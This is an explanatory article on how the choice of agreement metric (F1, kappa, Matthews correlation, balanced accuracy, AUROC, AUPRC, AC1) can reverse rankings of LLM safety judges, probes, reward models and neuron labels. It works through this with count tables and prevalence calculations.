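# How the choice of agreement metric changes conclusions in alignment research

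## What an agreement metric measures

An agreement metric is a formula that turns a comparison between two sets of labels, scores or rankings into one number. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, relies heavily on these metrics because much of it involves building cheap substitutes for something expensive or hidden. For example, a language model may grade answers in place of a person, or a small classifier may read another model's internal state in place of an investigator. Researchers then have to measure how well the substitute matches what it replaces, and there is more than one reasonable formula for this. Two such formulas can rank the same substitutes in opposite orders on the same data. This happens most often when the data has two classes and one is rare, as dangerous requests and policy violations usually are.

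### Four comparisons

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons, and each neuron takes a numerical value, its activation, on every input. A neuron label is a short text description of what activates a neuron, such as "pets" for one that responds to pictures of dogs and cats. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also label the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to break a layer's activations into more interpretable components. To score a label, they compare the inputs that fit it with the inputs that activate the neuron or feature. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and just over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or better. These scores help researchers decide which candidate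 label to keep and whether to trust it when looking inside a model for biased reasoning or deception.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe requires far less extra computation than having a second language model read every request. The paper compares the probe's output with a ground truth, which for the short attack prompts came from cybersecurity experts. The choice of which probe to deploy and the score at which the system should step in both depend on this comparison.

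A judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models, and researchers usually check it by seeing whether its verdicts match people's. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pointwise judging, where the judge assesses one response at a time, for example to decide whether it violates a safety policy, from pairwise judging, where the judge picks the better of two responses. Developers use the judge they choose to estimate how often each new model misbehaves, and those estimates inform release decisions.

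A reward model gives each response a single score for quality. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or an automated check preferred one, and in the standard formulation, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set out in *RewardBench 2*, the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ of two responses imply a probability that the first is the better one:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

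Reward models are commonly tested on accuracy, which is how often they give the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of what developers want to know. They use a reward model to train a language model or to pick the best of several sampled answers, so they want to know which reward model will produce the better system. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) calls the relevant quantity policy regret, which is how much worse a model trained on the imperfect reward does, by the true reward, than one trained on the true reward.

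### One table and the numbers in it

When both sides of a comparison are yes-or-no labels, four counts fully describe how they match. Collot and colleagues give these counts for Judge A, which checked 1,000 responses for safety violations. The reference labels mark 83 as violations, so the prevalence (the share of items that truly belong to the positive class) is 8.3%.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
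|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags it | 63 (true positives, TP) | 133 (false positives, FP) | 196 |
| Judge A passes it | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 784 (true negatives, TN) | 804 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

A competing Judge B, on the same responses, had 47 true positives, 69 false positives, 36 false negatives and 848 true negatives. It flagged fewer responses, missed more violations and raised fewer false alarms. The common metrics follow from the counts:

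| Metric | Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| Recall (true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.759 | 0.566 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.321 | 0.405 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.855 | 0.925 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and specificity | 0.807 | 0.746 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.452 | 0.472 |
| IoU (intersection over union) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.292 | 0.309 |
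| Cohen's kappa | see below | 0.379 | 0.416 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it did not flag. The false positive rate (FPR) is one minus specificity, and it is 14.5% for Judge A.

Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity weighted by prevalence, as Powers (2020) shows in *Evaluation*, so nearly 92% of the weight in this table falls on specificity. Balanced accuracy weights the two equally. It ranks classifiers in the same order as Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate.

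F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Neither F1 nor IoU counts true negatives, so another ten thousand correctly passed responses would leave both unchanged. F1 equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), which rises with IoU, so the two metrics always rank candidates in the same order.

Cohen's kappa takes raw agreement and subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the formula as

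$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Judge A flags 19.6% of responses and the reference labels mark 8.3%. Two raters working at random at those rates would both say "violation" 1.6% of the time and both say "no violation" 73.7% of the time, so $p_e$ is about 0.754. Judge A's accuracy of 0.847 therefore covers only 38% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. A relative of kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, handles more than two raters and ordered scales.

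### Measures for graded scores

Many of these comparisons involve numbers, such as neuron activations or probe outputs, instead of verdicts. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is the average product of each item's two deviations from their means, divided by both standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. In OpenAI's method for neuron labels, a language model that has only the label predicts the neuron's activation on each token (a word or word fragment), and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation applied to the values' ranks. It ignores the size of the gaps between values, so the highest activation counts the same whether it exceeds the next highest by a little or a lot.

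If one side is binary and the other graded, the usual summary is AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate as the flagging threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset and an AUPRC equal to the proportion of positive items.

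AUROC and AUPRC can rank the same two probes in opposite orders. Suppose two probes each rank ten items, two of which are positive. Probe X puts the positives in places 1 and 6, and Probe Y puts them in places 2 and 4. AUROC is the fraction of the sixteen positive-negative pairs that a probe orders correctly. X orders twelve correctly and Y thirteen, so Y has the higher AUROC, 0.81 to 0.75. AUPRC, calculated here as the mean of the precision at each positive, is higher for X. Its precisions are 1/1 and 2/6, with a mean of 0.67, while Y's are 1/2 and 2/4, with a mean of 0.50.

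McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain the difference with a pair of identities. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen positive item and $\pi$ the prevalence. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

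The extra denominator is the share of all items that score above $t$. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers AUPRC a lot, whereas a misordered pair lowers AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. Probe Y made this kind of error at the top by ranking a negative item first.

### Choices that are not the metric

Papers that seem to make the same comparison but report different numbers often differ in something other than the metric's formula. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) makes this explicit for neuron labels by writing evaluations from 19 earlier studies in one notation, in which the metric is one of several components.

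One such component is the source of the reference labels. To decide which images contain the concept "pet", a researcher can ask people, use an existing labelled dataset, ask a model, or generate new pictures from the prompt "pet" and take the prompt as the label. With the last method, ordinary images serve as the negatives, though some of them surely show pets. Reward model benchmarks also mix label sources. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues use verifier programs to determine which answers are correct on precise instruction following, while on factuality they keep a label only if two language models independently agree on it. The headline score averages over both kinds of label.

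An agreement score also depends on which items are compared. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scores an SAE label by a correlation over five text fragments that activate the feature strongly and five random ones, but its protocol also allows only strong fragments or only random ones, so one formula can give three different scores. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that one scorer gave higher scores on stored snippets than on natural stretches of text, but did not show that the ranking of the labels changed. The size of the items matters too. In detection, a model decides whether a whole passage fits the label, while in fuzzing it decides whether the right words in the passage are marked. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a label which identifies the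 right tokens but not their contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

Agreement also depends on whether ties are counted, even when the formula stays the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared GPT-4's pairwise verdicts with those of human experts and found that the share of matching verdicts was 66% with ties and 85% without them. Leaving out ties also raises the agreement expected from random verdicts from 33% to 50%.

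The threshold is a separate choice from the metric, though the two are easily confused. A probe produces a score, and its recall and precision can be calculated only after someone has decided what score counts as an alarm. A detector's operating point is the threshold it runs at, together with the resulting recall and false positive rate. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Other weights would change the probe's recall but not its AUROC. The false positive rate can also change after deployment, even if the threshold stays fixed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates to the underlying model shift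 this rate while AUROC hardly changes.

*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image-analysis systems, recommends fixing one threshold for all metrics before computing any of them, because otherwise performance looks better than it is. Studies of neuron labels do not always do this. Researchers must decide what share of activations counts as "firing", and Oikarinen and colleagues typically chose the share that did best for each metric on a small validation set. Their comparison of yes-or-no metrics therefore partly compares each metric at its own best threshold.

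### Which side counts as the truth

Recall and precision differ only in which set of labels is treated as the truth. If we took Judge A's verdicts as the truth and the reference labels as the guesses, the 133 false positives would become false negatives and the 20 false negatives would become false positives. Recall would fall from 0.759 to 0.321, and precision would rise from 0.321 to 0.759. Accuracy, F1, IoU and kappa would not change, because they treat the two kinds of error alike. Balanced accuracy would drop to 0.648 for Judge A and 0.682 for Judge B, which would put B ahead. AUROC and AUPRC also depend on which set is treated as the truth.

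When researchers compare a neuron with its label, neither is obviously the truth, unlike a set of expert labels. They can ask how well the label predicts the neuron, or how well the neuron detects the concept in the label. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron as the truth, as does much of the neuron-label literature, but other papers do the opposite, so definitions of precision conflict. When the neuron is the truth, "recall" is the chance that the concept is present given that the neuron fires. Researchers measure this when they show people the images that most activate a neuron and ask whether the label fits, but most readers would probably call it precision.

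Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate why the choice of metric matters with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Recall (neuron as truth) | Precision (neuron as truth) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct label is "pet", the much too broad label "animal" scores just as well on recall, and the much too narrow "cat" scores just as well on precision. A reader who confuses the two metrics will expect the wrong kind of bad label to score well.

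### When a change of metric matters

Switching from one metric to another can change the scores without changing how judges rank. Going from F1 to IoU lowers Judge A's score from 0.452 to 0.292 but can never change which judge is ahead. Even a large drop may not help in choosing between judges. Norman and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, a widely used set of pairwise comparisons, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for all 21 judges. A drop that large should make readers less impressed by "85% agreement", but if it were the same for every judge, it would give no reason to pick a different one.

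The choice of metric can also change which judge ranks higher. On the same 1,000 responses, Judge A scores higher than Judge B on balanced accuracy but lower on accuracy, F1 and kappa.

The choice of metric can also change a decision without changing the ranking, because many decisions rest on a cut-off. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) put 54 judges through two filters. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those reached the top tier on kappa, which required agreeing with people about as well as people agree with each other. Some of that nine-judge gap comes from where the two thresholds were set, so this kind of case is weaker evidence about the metrics themselves than a change in ranking is.

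A reversal occurs when changing the metric changes which candidate ranks higher or which decision follows. A change only in the size of the number does not count. Some ranking changes also have no practical consequences. If a developer needs a single judge, it hardly matters which of two losing candidates came fifteenth. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes matching each metric to the decision problem implicit in it. On that view, the dispute between Judge A and Judge B can't be settled without knowing what the judge will be used for.

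## What the formulas imply when one class is rare

Only 83 of the 1,000 responses that Judge A and Judge B checked were violations, and on several metrics this share alone determines which judge scores higher. If a judge's recall and false positive rate stay fixed, the four counts depend only on the prevalence, so we can recalculate every metric for a test set with more or fewer violations.

### Where the two judges change places

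For $N$ responses with prevalence $\pi$, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive the counts from the rates. With TPR for recall, they are

$$TP = N\pi\,\text{TPR},\quad FN = N\pi(1-\text{TPR}),\quad FP = N(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR},\quad TN = N(1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})$$

Judge A's recall is 0.193 higher than Judge B's (0.759 against 0.566), and its false positive rate is 0.070 higher (0.145 against 0.075). Judge A therefore has the higher accuracy when its extra correct flags outnumber its extra false alarms:

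$$0.193\,\pi > 0.070\,(1-\pi)$$

This holds once the prevalence passes 26.6%. Substituting the counts into the formula for F1 gives a similar condition:

$$\pi\,(\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B) > (1-\pi)\,(\text{TPR}_B\,\text{FPR}_A-\text{TPR}_A\,\text{FPR}_B)$$

The bracketed term on the right equals 0.025, so Judge A has the higher F1 when prevalence is above 11.5%. Each of the other metrics has its own prevalence at which the judges' ranking changes.

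| Metric | Ahead at 8.3% | Judge A leads when prevalence is |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Judge B | above 26.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | Judge B | above 14.5% |
| F1 | Judge B | above 11.5% |
| Matthews correlation | Judge A, barely | above 7.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Judge A | anything |
| Precision | Judge B | never |

If half the test set were violations, Judge A would have the higher F1, 0.80 to 0.69. If 13% were violations, the judge with the higher F1 would have the lower kappa.

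Precision is the exception in the table because its value depends heavily on prevalence, but prevalence never changes which of two classifiers has the higher precision. For a classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, precision drops from 0.889 when half the items are positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand is. But at any given prevalence, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to false positive rate. Judge B has the higher ratio, so it has the higher precision on every test set.

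A metric can be "prevalence-dependent" without changing which judge scores higher. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) sort 22 metrics into eleven that change when only the class mix changes and eleven that don't. Of the eleven that change, four (precision, negative predictive value and their complements) keep Judge A and Judge B in the same order at every prevalence. The other seven, including F1, reverse their order at some prevalence. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) proves that F1 falls whenever prevalence falls and error rates stay fixed, but F1 falls faster for some judges than for others.

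The prevalence of the positive class in a test set is often arbitrary. Chicco and colleagues point out that in many medical studies it depends on how many healthy controls the researchers happened to recruit. Test sets for judges have the same problem, since violations are rare and expensive to collect. If one team tested two judges on ordinary traffic and another team tested the same two on a set enriched with violations, they could disagree about which judge has the higher F1.

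The calculation assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the class mix changes. If a team enriches its test set with unusually blatant violations, recall will also rise, and the crossing points above will no longer apply.

### The Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the Pearson correlation applied to two sets of yes-or-no labels:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

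Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because a classifier needs good results in all four cells of the table to score well. Its relation to balanced accuracy is simple. If $\beta$ is the share of items that the classifier flags and $J$ is recall minus the false positive rate, then

$$\text{MCC} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\beta(1-\beta)}}$$

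Judge A has the higher $J$, 0.614 to 0.491. But it flags 19.6% of responses when only 8.3% are violations, so the square root multiplies its $J$ by 0.69. Judge B flags 11.6%, so its factor is 0.86. The products are 0.427 for Judge A and 0.423 for Judge B.

The two judges are effectively tied on this coefficient. If Judge B had caught one more violation, it would lead by 0.432 to 0.427. *Mind your prevalence!* gives a formula for the coefficient in terms of recall, specificity and prevalence, so we can recalculate it with the two classes equally common. Judge A would then have a clear lead, 0.62 to 0.53.

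The Matthews correlation does not generally favor the same judge as balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues describe a second pair of judges, here called Judges C and D, evaluated on 1,000 responses with 200 violations. Judge C caught 50 violations with 20 false alarms, and Judge D caught 40 with none.

| Metric | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.830 | 0.840 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.353 | 0.408 |
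| F1 | 0.370 | 0.333 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.298 | 0.286 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.613 | 0.600 |

This time F1 and kappa give the same ranking as balanced accuracy, while the Matthews correlation gives the same ranking as accuracy. Which metrics agree depends on the pair of candidates, so a reader can't use one pair to predict which will agree on another.

Chicco and colleagues favour the Matthews correlation over balanced accuracy, noting that a classifier can have a Matthews correlation of 0.2 while $J$ is 0.9. But they concede the main objection to it, which is that recall and specificity describe the classifier completely, while a metric that includes prevalence describes its performance on one dataset. If that dataset's prevalence is arbitrary, they write, it might be best to ignore such metrics.

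### A label that is twice too broad

Balanced accuracy gives the same ranking whatever the make-up of the test set. This is a serious weakness for neuron labels, even though it has made balanced accuracy look like the safe choice so far.

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs, and a proposed label fits those 100 inputs and 100 others. If the neuron's activity is the ground truth, the label has 100 true positives, 100 false positives, no false negatives and 99,800 true negatives.

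| Metric | Score of the label |
|---|---|
| Recall | 1 |
| Precision | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.667 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.666 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.707 |
| Accuracy | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 |

The neuron is silent on half of the 200 inputs that the label fits. These 100 errors barely lower balanced accuracy, which divides them by the 99,900 inputs on which the neuron is silent. They lower precision much more, because it divides them by the 200 inputs that the label fits, and F1 and kappa fall as well.

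This can rank a much worse label first. Suppose one label fits 10,000 inputs, including the right 100, and another fits 90 of the right 100 and nothing else. The second label scores higher on F1 (0.95 to 0.02), but the first scores slightly higher on balanced accuracy (0.9505 to 0.9500). A researcher who selected labels by balanced accuracy would keep the first label, even though 99% of the inputs it fits are wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues built sanity tests for neuron labels that check for this kind of failure.

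The errors that balanced accuracy barely penalizes depend on whether the neuron or the concept in the label is treated as the truth. If the concept is the truth and the neuron is the detector, the label that is twice too broad gets a balanced accuracy of 0.75, since the neuron misses half of the concept. Labels that are too narrow are then barely penalized, and one that fits only 50 of the neuron's 100 active inputs would score 0.9997. F1 gives both faulty labels 0.667, whichever side is treated as the truth.

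Prevalence also explains why balanced accuracy can work for judges but fail for labels. With 8.3% of responses harmful, Judge A's 133 false alarms were 14.5% of the harmless responses, enough to lower its balanced accuracy. But a label with a prevalence of 0.1% can be applied to twice as many items and its false positive rate will rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, which barely affects balanced accuracy.

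### High agreement, low kappa

When one class is rare, kappa's correction for chance can subtract nearly all of the observed agreement. Feinstein and Cicchetti called this a paradox in 1990. Two invented tables of 100 items show the effect.

| | Even classes | Skewed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 45 | 88 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 2 |
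| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Each pair of raters disagrees on ten items. In the skewed table, each rater says yes 93% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 87% of items. The observed agreement of 90% is only 3 points higher, out of a possible 13.

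It is debatable whether this is a defect of kappa. In the skewed table, at least one rater said no on twelve items, but both said no on only two of them. That should worry anyone who cares about the rare class, and raw agreement hides it. Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on yes and agreement on no separately. These are the F1 scores of the two classes, here 0.95 and 0.29, and together they are more informative than kappa.

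A second oddity, harder to defend than the first, is that kappa can rise when two raters differ more in how often they say yes. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare pairs of raters who agree on 60% of items. When one rater says yes to 60% of items and the other to 70%, kappa is 0.13. When the shares are 60% and 30%, kappa is 0.26. The second pair would agree less often by chance, so the same raw agreement produces a higher kappa.

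The first paradox also occurs with AI judges. In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), three language models judged whether a deliberately weak model had failed on adversarial prompts, and they nearly always decided that it had. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of verdicts, yet kappa ranged from −0.05 to −0.11. The published percentages are consistent with 30 responses (the size of the pilot, though the paper gives 45), of which the judges passed one, three and three, with no two judges passing the same response. If the two more lenient judges had passed one response in common, their kappa would have been 0.26 instead of −0.11. With so few passes, kappa gives very little information about how well these judges would agree on a more even set. Khandelwal recommends also reporting disagreement by category, which here showed that the judges split on a third of the instruction-following prompts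 and on none of the reasoning prompts.

### PABAK and AC1

Researchers who distrust kappa on skewed data often replace it with one of two alternatives. The first is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. For two categories, its formula is

$$\text{PABAK} = 2p_o - 1$$

where $p_o$ is raw agreement. The name suggests a correction based on the data, but the formula contains neither the prevalence nor the raters' habits. It stretches raw agreement onto a scale from −1 to 1. PABAK therefore ranks any set of judges exactly as raw agreement does, and switching from one to the other can never produce a reversal. Judge A gets 0.694 and Judge B 0.790, the same order as on accuracy.

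Switching from kappa to PABAK puts Judge D ahead of Judge C, because D has higher accuracy but lower kappa.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) check human labels for a judge benchmark using PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa. Their raw agreement of 92%, 96% and 98% becomes PABAKs of 0.84, 0.92 and 0.96, which only rescale the same information. In the set with 92% agreement, the two annotators agreed that 183 of 200 pairs were equivalent and agreed on only one other pair. None of the reported coefficients shows how little evidence there is of agreement on anything but the majority label.

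The second alternative, AC1, has a real adjustment in it. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, keeps kappa's structure but replaces the chance term:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - \gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2q(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the average of the two raters' shares of yes verdicts. The reasoning is that raters guess only on some items, and that very lopsided verdicts are a sign that little guessing took place. In support, Gwet calculates what happens to two raters who each have a recall and specificity of 0.9. They agree on 82% of items at any prevalence. As prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, kappa drops from 0.64 to 0.07, while AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.78. Two competent raters, on this view, should not look unreliable just because the trait is rare.

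Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's chance term, $\gamma = 2q(1-q)$, is the wrong quantity because it is how often two raters would disagree if each independently said yes with probability $q$. In the skewed table above, kappa's chance term is 0.87 and AC1's is 0.13, which add up to one. AC1 therefore rises with skew, while kappa falls.

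AC1 can be high even when two raters' answers are unrelated. If each rater says yes to 90% of items, they will agree 82% of the time and get an AC1 of 0.78, the same score that Gwet's competent raters get at 1% prevalence. Even if they disagree as often as their yes rates permit, their AC1 is 0.76, while their kappa is −0.11.

This objection seems to rule out using AC1 to show that a judge can recognise a rare class. Gwet's example also supports AC1 less than it appears to. At 1% prevalence, a rater with a 10% false positive rate is wrong on about eleven of every twelve items it flags, so a low score fairly reflects the quality of its flags. AC1 may still be useful where only overall consistency matters, but the verbal scale that calls a kappa above 0.8 "almost perfect" doesn't apply to AC1.

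Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another coefficient, Bangdiwala's B, partly because it stays close to raw agreement when one class is rare. In one of their tables, the raters both say yes 90 times, disagree ten times and never both say no. B is 0.895, AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is −0.05. Readers interested in overall consistency will interpret these values quite differently from readers interested in the rare class.

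### AUROC or AUPRC

The same dispute exists for graded scores, such as those of probes. Prevalence doesn't affect AUROC, but AUPRC falls as positives become rarer. Many researchers conclude from this that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of those, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most commonly cited paper, with 144 citations, recommends looking at the precision-recall curve when data are imbalanced, but never says that the area under it is the better way to compare models.

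AUPRC gives more weight than AUROC to mistakes near the top of the ranking, so the choice between them depends on whether those mistakes matter more, which class imbalance doesn't determine. Imbalance can, however, change which probe has the higher AUPRC. Suppose two probes each rank ten items, two of them positive. Probe V puts the positives in places 2 and 10, which gives an AUPRC of 0.35, and Probe W puts them in places 3 and 6, which gives 0.33. If negatives became less common and both probes kept the same false positive rates, W would have the higher AUPRC once positives made up more than a third of the items. W has the higher AUROC at any class balance, 0.63 to V's 0.44.

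AUROC can look too good when positives are rare, as defenders of AUPRC often say. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate may well have an AUROC above 0.99, yet if one request in 10,000 is an attack, only about one alarm in 112 will be real. McDermott and colleagues answer that the size of the number is irrelevant when comparing models, and what matters is whether the metric rewards the right improvements. They are right about choosing between two probes, but a developer deciding whether any probe is good enough to deploy still needs to know its precision.

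Hand objected, in Baygin and colleagues' summary, that AUROC weighs misclassification errors differently for different classifiers, so it doesn't judge them all by the same standard. Saito and Rehmsmeier preferred precision-recall plots for imbalanced data, but Collot and colleagues note that summaries based on precision can be very uncertain on small test sets.

McDermott and colleagues also raise a fairness problem. When a dataset mixes two groups and positives are far rarer in one of them, the ranking mistake whose correction raises AUPRC most tends to be in the group with more common positives. Their proof assumes that scores for the low-prevalence group are accurate probabilities and takes the limit as that group's prevalence approaches zero. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly shuffled a ranking slightly and kept the best of 15 versions. Selecting by AUPRC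 made AUROC worse for the low-prevalence group, while selecting by AUROC improved both groups together. On four real datasets, results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias grew as the prevalences diverged. A safety monitor that covers one common and one very rare kind of misuse has the same structure, although they did not test one.

They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular application in mind, or when misses are serious, since the threshold will then be low. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are serious and only the top of the ranking will be examined, as in picking molecules for expensive laboratory tests. Safety monitoring fits neither description well, because a missed attack is serious but traffic is so heavy that the threshold has to be high. AUROC and AUPRC therefore both average over many thresholds that nobody would use.

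### How many false alarms one violation is worth

Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, a rate of four extra false alarms for each extra violation caught. Every metric in the dispute has an implicit limit on that rate. The limit is the rate at which Judge A's score would fall to Judge B's.

| Metric | False alarms allowed per extra violation caught |
|---|---|
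| Accuracy | 1.0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 2.9 |
| F1 | 3.2 |
| Matthews correlation | 4.1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 11.0 |

The actual rate of 4.0 is above the first three limits and below the last two, which is why the metrics disagree. It is close to the Matthews limit, so the Matthews result was narrow.

Probably no one would choose these limits deliberately. The limit for F1 is 2/F1 − 1, so it shrinks as judges get better. At an F1 of around 0.9, it is only 1.2 false alarms per extra violation caught. The limit for balanced accuracy is the ratio of harmless responses to violations in the test set, so it depends on prevalence even though the score itself does not. It would be 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 1 at a prevalence of 50%, the same as for accuracy.

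No formula determines how many false alarms a team should accept to catch one more violation. A team whose staff read every flagged response might accept two and choose Judge B. A team screening for instructions on building weapons might accept a hundred and choose Judge A. If the judge is used only to compare violation rates between models, nobody acts on individual flags, and Collot and colleagues base their case for balanced accuracy on that use. Once a team has chosen a number, it can multiply each judge's misses by that number, add the false alarms and pick the judge with the lower total, provided that violations are as prevalent in the test set as in the traffic the judge will screen.

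## Neuron labels tested where the right answer is known

The formulas imply that balanced accuracy will barely penalize a label that is much too broad for its neuron. Researchers can test this, and find out which metrics do better, on neurons whose correct label they already know. They can make the correct label less accurate and see whether its score falls, or score it alongside wrong labels and see whether it ranks highest.

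Oikarinen and colleagues did both. They described 19 earlier studies in a common notation that reduces each evaluation to two lists, one of how strongly the neuron activated on each input and one of how well the label fitted that input. This makes it easy to compare methods that look very different. For example, asking people whether a label fits a neuron's top images measures recall, while checking a neuron against a labelled image dataset usually measures IoU. They tested 18 metrics, including some, such as AUPRC, that they had not found in earlier work on neuron labels.

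### Damaging a correct label

A label marks each input as positive if it fits and negative if it doesn't. The missing-labels test starts with the correct marks and removes each positive mark with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to all pets. The extra-labels test starts with the same correct marks and adds positive marks to random inputs until there are about twice as many. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for the same neuron.

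They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the damage lowered a neuron's score by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric had to register the damage more than 90% of the time in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. The real neurons came from eight settings, including image classifiers, detectors of bird attributes and the outputs of GPT-2 for common tokens. These are the averages for real neurons:

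| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson) | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fail |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | fail |
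| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | fail |

Cosine similarity is the Pearson correlation without subtracting each list's mean. Recall fails the test that adds positive marks because extra marks can never lower it. Precision fails the test that deletes marks at random because the share of correct ones stays about the same, so the score rises roughly as often as it falls. Spearman's correlation mostly reflects the nearly meaningless order of the many inputs that neither activate the neuron nor fit the label.

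The researchers also replaced the random damage with real categories, such as the next broader category in the WordNet dictionary, and the same metrics in the table passed and failed. But some results were weaker than the averages suggest. In the final layer of a scene classifier, deleting half the marks lowered F1 for only 57% of neurons and AUPRC for 84%. For correlation, the share was at least 97% in every setting, which makes its pass the most convincing.

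Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human raters that had used a passing metric. Cost is a likely reason, since measuring recall only requires people to look at inputs that activate the neuron, while most other metrics also require judgments on many inputs unrelated to the label. Existing studies typically check only the highest-activating inputs, so *Beyond Top Activations*, a follow-up by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, proposes cheaper ways to crowdsource these judgments.

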